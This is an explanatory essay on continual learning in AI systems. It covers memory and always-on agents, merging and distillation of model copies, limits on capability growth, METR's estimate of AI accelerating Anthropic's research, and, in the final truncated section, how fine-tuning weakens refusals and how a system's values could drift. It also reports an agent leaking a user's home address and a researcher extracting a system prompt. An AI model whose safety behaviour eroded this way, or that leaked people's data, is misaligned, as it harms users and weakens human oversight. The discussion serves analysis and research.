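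xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has made the boldest claims about learning from users. When Grok posted antisemitic messages on X in July 2025, the company said in a statement quoted by CBS News that X's millions of users helped it quickly find where training could be improved and update the model. In March 2026 Musk said that Grok 4.20 was getting weekly upgrades, according to BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post on a shop's blog. AIgazine describes the weekly cycle as deploying the model, collecting feedback, learning from it and checking the result with A/B tests before the next release. Neither is a strong source, and there seems to be no technical account from the company of what changed each week or how much of it came from users. Even if the description is accurate, it's a case of frequent retraining with a separate release each time.

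Google has published a method that would go further. On 27 October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a model that alternates between "wake" and "sleep". According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the method builds on their earlier Nested Learning design and adds a schedule for moving information from the parts of the model that update quickly to those that update slowly. During sleep, the model takes no input, and training moves what the fast-updating parts have learned into unused weights to avoid overwriting older knowledge. The model then generates practice examples that mix different subjects and trains on the best of them. When tested on translating a series of unfamiliar languages, the model forgot almost nothing of the earlier languages, while a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning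 forgot them.

This comes closer to learning on the job than anything the laboratories are known to have deployed, but it is still research. One of its tests, on mathematical reasoning, used a model with only 8 billion weights. Social media posts claimed that the model improves itself, but according to Google, people set the training rules and the model's structure stays fixed.

Companies that want an assistant to learn their business can already change the software around a frozen model. Devotion is developing a separate model that continuously learns how an organisation works and uses this to refine each prompt before it reaches the frontier model. Mark Girolami, a co-founder, attributes frontier models' failure to learn from an organisation mainly to how developers design and deploy systems, and not necessarily to a basic limit of the models. Noeri's system may change the instructions,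 the tools, the choice of model for each step and, where worthwhile, a model's weights. It explains every change and sends it to a person for approval. This process is slower than Cursor's loop, but a firm could reject a wrong rule about payment terms before it affected any invoices.

### What assistants keep, and what companies may train on

Most users see an assistant learn through its stored memory. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, mostly saved what people asked it to save. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system, released in 2026, in which a background process goes through many past conversations and builds a picture of the user. It can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Users can read a summary of these memories and correct it. The system has little to do with Google's similarly named sleep method,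 because it doesn't change the model's weights.

Always-on agents collect more information, since they work in the background and connect to people's other accounts. OpenAI introduced its version, Dots, on 29 September 2026. Each agent has its own cloud computer, carries context between apps and can use saved passwords without showing them to the model, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. OpenAI also says that the agent learns from user feedback. In Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*, Samir Ahmed, who leads the work on Dots, says his agent has learned that his wife likes matcha and which playgrounds suit his two-year-old son, and it now suggests a family outing every Sunday. OpenAI says it doesn't use such notes for advertising. It hasn't disclosed how much weight the agent gives each piece of information when it makes a recommendation.

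Meta's agent, Muse, shows what can go wrong with such a memory. In October Wired published details of Muse's internal instructions, which a researcher had extracted. Infobae's *Cuál es la diferencia entre los asistentes ChatGPT, IA Dots de OpenAI* (2026) reports that Muse automatically creates a page on each person in the user's life, with the history of the relationship, shared interests and dates such as birthdays. Those people never agreed to this, and some may never have used Muse. One user reported that the agent had offered his home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace. A model with a detailed memory can therefore cause some of the harm that people might expect only from a model that updates its weights, even if its own weights never change.

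The company's rules and the user's settings determine whether any of this reaches a later model's weights. Meta may train its models on what people put into Muse unless they turn that off. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, and that people on personal plans can opt out of letting it use their conversations and their agents' work. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that users of its consumer plans could choose whether it trained on their chats and coding sessions.

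Rules like these set limits on what a company may use, but readers can't tell from them how much it uses, which conversations it selects or how many months pass before a correction affects a released model. Ahmed's agent can act on his son's taste in playgrounds by the following Sunday, but other families could benefit only through a later round of training, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it trains models on such lessons.

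## Can the lessons of many copies be combined?

When one copy of an assistant learns a firm's payment terms or a child's taste in playgrounds, the lesson helps other people only if it reaches the copies they use. The deployment argument requires copies to share lessons across the whole economy. Patel argued that nothing in physics rules this out, but a developer would still have to choose a method. The developer can pool the copies' records and train one model on them, combine the changes in the copies' weights, use many specialist models to train one student model, or let all copies read the same notes.

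### Pooling the records

The simplest method is to collect what every copy saw and did, then train a single model on all of it. The volume is large but not unreasonable. At the rate assumed earlier, a million copies produce 12 billion tokens an hour, so they would take about 115 days to produce 33 trillion. That is the amount the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train the largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Training on everything would therefore be like doing about three such pretraining runs a year.

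Pooling also works well on a small scale. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) fine-tuned 13 models on two groups of four customer-support tasks, such as summarising calls and working out what a customer wants, using data from the business phone company Dialpad and from public collections. On the public tasks, a separate specialist for each task beat one model trained on all four by an average of only 1.2 points. On Dialpad's calls, the gap was within 2.5 points for 12 of the 13 models.

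Training on the tasks one after another gave much worse results. A model with 8 billion weights identified customers' intentions 99.5% of the time when trained on that task alone, but only 25.9% of the time after it was then trained on three other tasks. Pooling avoids this loss for the same reason that replay does.

### Adding and averaging weight changes

If the records can't leave the places where the copies work, each copy can train on its own and send back only what changed. Suppose all copies start from the same base weights θ₀ and copy *i* ends with the weights θᵢ. Its change is *v*ᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, and the merged model is

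θ = θ₀ + Σᵢ αᵢ *v*ᵢ

With *k* copies, setting every αᵢ to 1/*k* averages the changes, while setting every αᵢ to 1 adds them in full.

Suppose two copies of the earlier two-weight network start with both weights at 0. One learns to map the input (1, 0) to 2, and the other learns to map (0, 1) to 2, so their changes are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The average of these changes is (1, 1), so the merged network outputs 1 for both inputs, and each lesson is only half learned. The sum is (2, 2), which keeps both lessons. But if both copies had learned the first lesson, adding their changes would give (4, 0) and an output of 4, while averaging would give the correct output of 2. The right scale for the combined change therefore depends on how much the copies' lessons overlap. With a million copies, averaging would keep only a millionth of a lesson that a single copy learned.

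Changes can also cancel out. If one firm's copy raises a weight by 2 and another firm's copy lowers it by 2, both the sum and the average are zero, and the merged model has learned nothing from either. TIES, a popular merging method, is designed to prevent this. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes how TIES prunes each change, chooses one sign for each weight, and combines only the changes that agree with that sign. In this example, the merged model would keep one firm's lesson and lose the other's.

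Federated learning repeats the averaging many times. A server sends the current weights to many devices or organisations, each trains briefly on its own data, and the server averages the changes they return. Google researchers proposed the method in 2016, and the company used it to improve word predictions on its phone keyboard. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists federated learning among the applications of merging.

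If every copy takes just one gradient step before the server averages, nothing is lost, because

(1/*k*) Σᵢ (−η ∇*L*ᵢ(θ₀)) = −η ∇[(1/*k*) Σᵢ *L*ᵢ](θ₀)

The right-hand side is the step that a model trained on the pooled data would have taken. But a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes. Sending that much from every copy after every step would be impractical, so the copies have to train for longer between rounds. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that their changes then approximate the joint training step less closely.

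### What happens with more copies, or longer apart

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured what each extra specialist adds. From each of seven base models, with between half a billion and 72 billion weights, they trained nine specialists in branches of mathematics, sciences and programming. They then merged these in different combinations, 10,866 in all. The average loss followed

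*L*(*N*, *k*) = *L*∞(*N*) + *A*(*N*)/(*k* + *b*)

*N* is the number of weights, *k* is the number of specialists, *L*∞ is the floor that the loss approaches as more specialists are merged, and *b* is a small constant. If *b* is ignored, adding a second specialist removes half of the loss above the floor, while adding a sixth removes only another thirtieth of the original amount. Most of the benefit came from the first five or six specialists. Larger models had lower floors.

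The derivation of this formula weakens the deployment argument. As the number of specialists grows, the average of their changes approaches what they have in common, and the floor is the loss of a model with only that common change. Averaging thousands of copies would therefore preserve what most jobs teach, such as checking one's work, and dilute what only one job teaches. The experiment may also make averaging look better than it is. It measured loss rather than success at tasks, and one model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote all the solutions used to train the specialists, so they may have had more in common than usual.

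Skorobogat, Roth and colleagues also found diminishing returns when they merged up to 20 image-recognition models (*Subspace-Boosted Model Merging*, 2025). They attribute this to "rank collapse", in which the merged change comes to depend on only a few independent directions, leaving little room for distinct lessons. Their correction improved results by more than 10%, which suggests that a better merging method can recover part of the loss.

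Long training makes merging harder too. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), averaging worked best when each specialist had received between a quarter and three quarters of the training that was best for it alone. When specialists were trained for five times as long as was best for them alone, the merged models lost 14 to 23 points on average. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that image specialists scored 88.4% on their own tasks after 256 training steps and 90.0% after 2,048, but with the usual methods, merging the less trained specialists produced a model about 3% more accurate than merging the more trained ones. A copy that had spent years mastering one profession might therefore be among the hardest to merge.

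*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. One copy of an 8-billion-weight model learned easier tasks and another learned harder ones, and merging them worked as well as training one model on both sets. The two copies' weight changes were almost perpendicular, like the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2). But on the 168 test tasks, the separate specialists did about as well as the merged models, so there was little to gain from combining them. In the customer-support study, where the specialists differed more, merging them never matched pooled training, and adding a fourth specialist brought no improvement.

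### Many teachers, one student

By 2026 several developers were combining specialists through distillation instead. DeepSeek distilled more than ten specialists into each V4 model, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven. The student writes an answer, and the specialist in that subject, such as mathematics or programming, serves as its teacher for each token, as in self-distillation. DeepSeek writes the loss as

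*L*(θ) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ KL(π_θ ‖ πᵢ)

where π_θ is the student, πᵢ is specialist *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the importance of that specialist. Unlike a merge, this compares what the models *do*, so two specialists can store their lessons in clashing weights and still teach the same student.

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested the main methods on the same six specialist models at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. All six came from one 35-billion-weight model, but extensive further training had moved them far from it. The last column shows how much of the specialists' average improvement each combined model kept.

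| Method | Average score | Improvement kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.10 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7 |
| Averaging the weights | 70.96 | 24.1 |
| Plain distillation from all six | 71.17 | 30.0 |
| Adding scaled weight changes | 71.42 | 37.1 |
| TIES | 71.61 | 42.3 |
| Best earlier distillation method | 72.95 | 79.8 |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 73.57 | 97.0 |
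| Six separate specialists | 73.67 | 100 |

*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of merging in a small decision-making model, counted a merge as a failure if it kept less than half of the specialists' gains. Every weight merge in the table would fail by that rule. But the specialists scored only 3.57 points higher than the original model, so expressing results as percentages of that gain makes modest differences in score look large.

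Plain distillation failed partly because it gave every token equal weight. Answers about general reasoning were about five times as long as answers about images, so they had far more influence on the student. Giving each specialist equal weight fixed this imbalance. Liang and colleagues also started the student from the average of all the models, chose questions that a specialist could answer and the original model couldn't, and used a frozen copy of the starting student as an extra teacher. Before a final round of repairs, the student kept 91.3% of the improvement with the frozen copy and 60.8% without it. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), feedback on following instructions similarly outweighed feedback on mathematics. The student was no better than one taught by the best single specialist until the researchers rescaled the feedback.

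The right method can therefore combine six specialist models into one with almost no loss. The process took about 585 hours of computing on a single advanced chip, which is very little. But it required specialists with a common origin and design, practice questions from each specialist's field, and tests to show which abilities lagged behind.

The combined model may also be unable to use its skills together. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained student models on two skills from two teachers, such as programming and reading long documents. On tasks that needed both skills at once, the students scored 18–24% below the better teacher. The student taught programming and reading long documents improved on each skill separately but hardly at all on programming tasks with long documents. Other students,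 distilled from specialists in mathematics, reached 96–103% of their teachers' scores on familiar kinds of problem but scored 2–16% below the model they had started from on harder problems.

Patel's model is supposed to gain from having every job's knowledge in one place, so this result counts against it more than a poor average score would. The result isn't final, because a stronger teacher and broader training data together eliminated the students' losses on harder problems. But broader data meant showing the student more of the situations it would face, and nobody can list in advance all the useful ways to combine knowledge from a thousand jobs.

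### A shared notebook

Copies can share written notes without any of this arithmetic. "Riverside Council: 60 days" and "Hillside Council: 30 days" can sit in the same store without weakening each other. Notes also include the conditions under which they apply, and one copy can use another's note minutes after it was written. A shared store will spread harmful notes just as quickly, including notes that change how the copies behave.

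Retrieval is already a weak point for one assistant's notes, and it gets harder at this scale. If each of a million copies saved one 50-token note a day, the store would hold 365 million notes after a year. A system that reserved 10,000 tokens of its context window for notes could read 200 at a time, or about one in 1.8 million. Merging duplicates would help a lot, but the store would still lack tacit knowledge, so it could hold at best part of what the copies learned.

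### Rival employers, secrets and separate weights

Some lessons conflict because the employers want different things. For example, a copy that buys steel learns to push prices down, while one that sells it learns to push them up. No merging rule can find a correct average of the two. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that even with distillation, each update still requires deciding which teacher is relevant, how much weight to give it and what to do when subjects conflict.

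Conflicting lessons can be combined if the model is told whom it is working for. Suppose the two-weight network's first input is always 1, and its second is 1 for the seller and −1 for the buyer. The seller needs the output 2 and the buyer needs −2. Starting from (0, 0), the seller's copy trains to (1, 1) and the buyer's to (−1, 1). Adding the changes gives (0, 2), which produces the right output for both. The changes to the first weight cancel, while the changes to the second, which multiplies the input identifying the employer, add together. Real employers differ in many more ways, and a developer may not know which differences matter.

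Confidentiality is harder to solve with a better algorithm, because the owner of a lesson may want to keep it private for the same reason that others would find it valuable. The clerk's firm would benefit from knowing that the council delays invoices without an order number, but the council's accounts office might not want its suppliers to know how it manages its cash. A law firm has a duty to keep its clients' secrets, and it would be unlikely to pay for an assistant that taught its best arguments to opposing counsel.

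Where records contain personal data, the law adds further limits. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect such data for stated purposes and restricts its reuse for incompatible ones. It also lets people demand erasure in many circumstances. The four methods differ in what they expose and in how easily a developer can undo them:

| Method | What leaves the customer | How to withdraw one customer's lesson |
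|---|---|---|
| Pooled records | The records | Train again without them |
| Merged weights | A change to the weights | Subtract it, if no one has trained the merged model since |
| Distillation | A specialist model and practice questions | Distil again without that specialist |
| Shared notes | The notes | Delete them |

Sending only weight changes keeps the original records local, but it doesn't guarantee secrecy, because a model can memorise and repeat parts of its training data. Jiang and colleagues list privacy, computation, cost and delay as limits on updating industrial models. They say these limits restrict what a developer can observe and can pull training away from what customers need.

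A developer could avoid the problem by giving each customer its own weights. For a 100-billion-weight model and 10,000 customers, that would mean storing 2 petabytes, and running the models would cost more than storing them. Developers keep costs down by running many users' requests through the same weights together. A customer with its own model would need its own machines, which would sit idle outside working hours. LoRA adapters reduce the storage to about 20 terabytes, if each is 1% of the model's size, and let customers share the rest of the weights. Either way, each customer's lessons stay separate, so this solution abandons the third premise.

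Laskar and colleagues point out that running several specialists also requires a reliable way to send each task to the right one. In their test, a specialist in chatbot replies scored 18.1 on questions about a company's products, compared with 39.6 for the specialist trained on such questions.

### Doesn't training on mixed data already work?

Pretraining teaches one model from contracts, recipes, chemistry and computer code, and the model can use what it learns from all of them. With enough records and permission to use them, a developer might be able to combine lessons from every job in the same way. Pooling records would even help with rare events. In a month, 216 similar firms could supply the 216 payment disputes that one firm would need 18 years to accumulate.

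However, people wrote most pretraining text for others to read, so readers of a textbook can usually learn what to do and why. Records of work rarely show which action caused the result. Adding other firms' records helps only if their councils behave in roughly the same way, and pooling adds no evidence for lessons that apply to only one employer.

Learning from results also seems harder to pool than learning from text. DeepSeek trained its earlier model with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, but in V4 it replaced that stage with distillation from specialist models. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning on mixed image tasks was good at all of them but fell short of what was possible on some. In the mathematics experiments by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, the model lost 15.7 points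 on harder problems with mixed reinforcement learning, compared with 11.2 with distillation from several teachers.

None of these experiments combined more than 20 specialists. Developers also chose the subjects and wrote tests for each one. Copies learning on the job would instead produce a mix of unsorted lessons, from work that often has no test.

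## How fast could capability grow through deployment?

Even if a developer could combine its copies' lessons without loss, the combined model might improve over months or decades. Sutskever expects broad deployment to bring rapid economic growth, but he told Patel that the speed of that growth is hard to predict. He said an AI that learns quickly would be a very efficient worker, but "the world is just really big", and different parts of it move at different speeds. He expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster but gave no figure.

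A frozen model could raise economic output for years as more firms adopt it, even though it learns nothing and its capabilities stay the same. The deployment argument depends on the model itself continuing to improve as people use it.

### How quickly the lessons run out

A simple calculation shows how that improvement might slow down. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the world's work contains *M* lessons, each equally likely to come up, and that all the copies together have *n* occasions to learn one. Every lesson reaches every copy at once, and no copy forgets anything. The chance that a particular lesson never comes up is about e^(−*n*/*M*), so the expected number of different lessons learned is

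*M*(1 − e^(−*n*/*M*))

The middle column below gives the result for a million lessons. The last column changes one assumption, so that half of the lessons are rare and together account for only 1% of occasions.

| Occasions to learn | Lessons learned, all equally likely | Lessons learned, half of them rare |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 91,000 |
| 1 million | 632,000 | 441,000 |
| 3 million | 950,000 | 528,000 |
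| 10 million | Nearly all | 591,000 |
| 100 million | All | 932,000 |

If there are a million equally likely lessons, the model learns 632,000 of them from the first million occasions and only 318,000 more from the next two million. At that point, 19 in 20 occasions repeat a lesson it already knows. A million copies with one occasion an hour each would get there in three hours. More copies would get there sooner, but the number of lessons available would be the same.

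The last column is probably closer to real work, where the clerk's assistant sees late payments every week but a customer's bankruptcy only once in ten years. In that column, learning 932,000 lessons takes about 100 million occasions, compared with 2.7 million when all lessons are equally common.

The calculation counts lessons without measuring their value, and one lesson about how to run an experiment could be worth thousands of lessons about invoices. It also leaves out the losses from merging. But it shows why a huge amount of experience doesn't by itself produce ever-faster growth.

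### Where new lessons could come from

Once the model has learned most of the available lessons, it can improve only as fast as new ones appear. Suppose there are a million lessons, a thousand new ones appear each day, and the model's copies have a million occasions a day to learn. When only a thousand lessons remain unlearned, one occasion in a thousand teaches the model something, so it learns a thousand lessons a day, as many as appear. Doubling the number of copies would halve the backlog, but the model would still learn only a thousand lessons a day.

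Harder work could supply some of the new situations a system learns from. A firm that trusts its assistant with invoices may next give it contract disputes, then negotiations with suppliers, and each step would expose it to situations it couldn't have met before. This source lasts as long as there is harder work that people already know how to do.

After that, new lessons have to come from discoveries. Growth could then accelerate, because discoveries often make further discoveries possible. If the stock of lessons grows in proportion to its size, at a continuous rate *g*, and the copies keep up, the stock doubles every ln 2/*g* years. At 10% a year, that takes about seven years. At 100%, it takes about eight months, which most people would call an explosion. So the case for an explosion through deployment depends on how the model's knowledge affects the rate of discovery. The number of jobs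 the model has mastered is only indirect evidence of that effect.

### What would slow it down

Experiments take time that faster thinking can't remove. If a share *w* of a project consists of waiting and the model does the rest *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

Suppose half the time needed to develop a drug is spent waiting for trial results. A model that does everything else ten times faster makes the project 1.8 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast model would only double the project's speed. A model could shorten the wait by designing better trials or running more of them at once, but some effects of a drug take years to appear.

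Customers can also be slow to adopt AI. In a November 2026 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, the economist Samuel Hammond puts adoption among the 500 largest US companies at about 50%, with very low spending. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, says he occasionally meets firms among the largest hundred that don't use coding agents at all. Ryan Petersen, who runs the logistics company Flexport, recalls a large European competitor telling him that it couldn't use AI because of German works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees. These are social media remarks rather than survey results, but they suggest that even an AI system that learns well on the job would enter some workplaces years before others, and it couldn't learn jobs it wasn't allowed to do.

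Regulation could have a similar effect, and differences between countries would leave the model with more experience of some economies than of others.

The copies also need computing power. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The company warned investors that it might still not get enough, because it competes for supply with larger companies that design their own chips. A developer also has to divide its computing power between running copies and training them.

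### Would the first company keep its lead?

Patel suspected that the first company with a learning loop would collect most of the benefits, since its model would accumulate everybody's skills. Sutskever replied that, so far, whenever one company has made an advance, others have rushed to produce something similar and competition has pushed prices down. Rivals wouldn't learn how the new learner worked from its release, but they would learn that it was possible. He also expected companies to specialise.

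The calculation above gives some support to both. Suppose the leader always has three times as much experience as its rival. If all lessons are equally common, the leader is 318,000 lessons ahead after three million occasions but only 50,000 ahead after nine million, because it is running out of lessons to learn. If half are rare, it is still 189,000 ahead after 99 million occasions. A lead in data should therefore last longest in work where rare cases matter, such as medicine or security.

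Studies of older systems mostly found limited returns to data. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari et al., 2019) found that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved as the company accumulated a longer history of its sales, although each additional period helped less. Data on more products in the same category mostly didn't help. Forecasts also improved for reasons that the amount of data didn't explain, which the paper attributes to better models and technology. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) found little evidence that search results became less accurate when search engines kept users' searches for less time.

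The Amazon result is some evidence against the deployment argument, since it suggests that a system learns more about a product from long experience of it than from short experience of many similar products. But forecasting programs and search engines learn much narrower lessons than a general model might, and a model that generalised well could apply more of what it learned from one product to the next. Cursor's experience is more relevant. Cursor needs large batches of interactions to get a usable signal, so a small rival would struggle to run the same loop, but Cursor hasn't published how its gains change with the number of users.

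Rivals may not need the same experience as the leader if they can train on its model's answers. Mowshowitz's newsletter calls GPT-6 Astra the new favourite target of fraudulent distillation, training a model on another company's outputs without permission. A company could hide the notes its model keeps about customers, but it has to show customers the answers it sells.

Customers also seem willing to switch. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI during that period, partly because its models were worse in practice. An assistant that had spent three years learning how the clerk's firm works would be harder to replace. That would give its maker an advantage with that firm, but not necessarily with others.

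Deployment also helps a leading company by bringing in money. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue pays for computing power, which is used to build better models. He calculated in May 2026 that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. This loop works even with frozen models. Its main weakness, as he notes, is that competition from open-source models holds prices down.

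### Using AI to improve AI

Recursive self-improvement avoids many of these delays. An AI company can test a new training method on its own computers without waiting for a hospital or a town council to adopt anything, and without needing customers' confidential information. A better learning algorithm would also help AI systems learn more from each experience, rather than just giving them more experiences as wider deployment does.

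METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the estimate very uncertain, and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

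The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative ways of doing the analysis, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

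METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that about 80% of it comes from using AI in research. If so, progress without AI's help would be roughly 1.2 times as fast as before. AI still helps mostly by assisting human researchers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the work. He also cites METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

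In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, because respondents put little effort into them and because an individual's speedup can differ from the company's. By the formula for waiting time, if staff did most of their work 12 times as fast but the company's progress only doubled, about 45% of the process must not have sped up at all.

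Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR accepted no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

### Anthropic's filings

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

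In August 2026, Anthropic said its models hadn't reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR later judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed it, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 2 November, in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it might reach the threshold imminently. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports from the same document that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer's average daily volume of code in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The gap between 45 and 2 suggests that volume of code is a poor measure of progress.

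Eight days later Anthropic amended the prospectus again. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. The documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said that this model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the company's determination concerns where its research is heading rather than that one model, and neither statement means that Claude can design its successor without people.

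The acceleration might also compound. If two years' worth of progress now takes one year, better models could make the next two years' worth take six months, and the two after that three months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, progress would become unlimited within a year after the first step, which is why simple extrapolations give such short timescales. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. It is uncertain whether it will. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

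### Was continual learning the bottleneck?

All of this happened even though no frontier laboratory is known to update a general model's weights from live use. Some people expected this. According to Transformer, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, calls continual learning a distraction for researchers and thinks that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Mowshowitz made a weaker claim, that models could transform the world even if they never learned continually.

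Mowshowitz's claim looks good so far, since frozen models are selling fast and helping to build better ones. Lambert's claim is harder to assess, because the index behind METR's estimate covers tasks that are well specified and easy to check. Learning on the job matters least for such tasks, since the instructions contain most of what a worker needs to know. METR warns that the index may overstate real improvement for this reason. On GDPx, a new test of agents' work in economically valuable fields, the best model scored just 12%, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter. The low score on this hard test shows that a great deal of work remains beyond these systems, but it doesn't show that a lack of continual learning is to blame.

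Frequent retraining may also do part of what continual learning was supposed to do. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models whose training finished in July, between August and September, and between September and October. A company that produces a new model every month or two can correct many faults without updating models while they are in use. Within each project, Anthropic's researchers remember what they have tried and tell the model what it needs to know, so people still do some of the learning.

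The evidence suggests that developers didn't need continual learning to make rapid progress on well-defined tasks or to use AI to speed up their own research. But nobody has shown that a frozen model can learn an unfamiliar job over several months as a new employee does, which was Patel's original complaint.

### Predictions and results

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on Patel's podcast that it would take about a decade to make AI agents work properly. He listed the lack of continual learning among their main faults.

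| Who | When | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds that by 2032 an AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | Open |
| Amodei | August 2025 | Continual learning is not as difficult as it seems | No deadline, and no general model known to learn live in its weights |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade until agents work properly | Open |
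| Sutskever | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years until a system learns as well as a person | Open |
| Douglas | By January 2026 | A satisfying solution to continual learning during 2026 | Unmet for weight updates, arguable for memory |

Douglas's prediction is the only one with a deadline this year. With a few weeks left, whether it has come true still depends on whether stored memory counts as a solution. Amodei said only that he had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. Self-distillation and Google's work on sleep are consistent with that view, but neither has yet produced a general model that learns from its users.

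Sutskever also predicted that existing methods would "go some distance and then peter out", while continuing to earn companies a great deal of money. A year later, they are earning that money, but progress hasn't slowed. People who expected steady progress also underestimated the pace. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's central estimate for Anthropic is well above that.

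The longer forecasts by Patel and Karpathy now look somewhat cautious, because AI that speeds up research could also speed up the search for a better learning algorithm. Patel's deadline is still more than five years away. A fair test of his forecast would be to give a model and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for six months and compare how much each improves.

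## Can a system's values change as it learns?

Learning during deployment can change what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. Pacchiardi and colleagues call these tendencies propensities, such as honesty and patterns of refusal. In this section, "values" means the most lasting propensities and doesn't imply that a system has feelings or convictions.

Before releasing a model, developers train it to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. While its weights stay frozen, no later training can undo this. A system that updates its weights while it works is trained further, this time to do its job well.

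A system's values could change in four ways as it learns. Harmless training could weaken its refusals, the job could reward bad behaviour, the system could reason its way to different goals, and its copies could pass values to one another. Researchers have tested the first two in experiments, while the case for the other two rests mostly on argument.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary data could unintentionally make it more willing to answer harmful requests. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) connects this problem to a later finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

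The first few tokens of a response matter because everything the model writes afterwards depends on them. A model that has written "I can't help with that" will probably go on to refuse, while one that has written "Here are the steps" will probably go on to answer. Suppose a model opens with a refusal in 98% of its responses to harmful requests. A developer then fine-tunes it on thousands of invoicing tasks, and in every example the response starts the work immediately. If this training lowers the share of refusals to 60%, the model answers 40% of harmful requests instead of 2%, although it has learned nothing new about harm.

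Some lost refusals may be hidden rather than erased, like some of the facts that Palit and colleagues studied, but the user receives a harmful answer either way.

Guo and colleagues tested what happens when one round of fine-tuning follows another. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from 2023, on medicine, then law, then programming, and in a longer test on finance and science too. Each subject had about 5,000 examples. Their safety score averages the share of harmful requests refused, a measure of truthfulness and a measure of freedom from social bias:

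| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Programming | Finance | Science |
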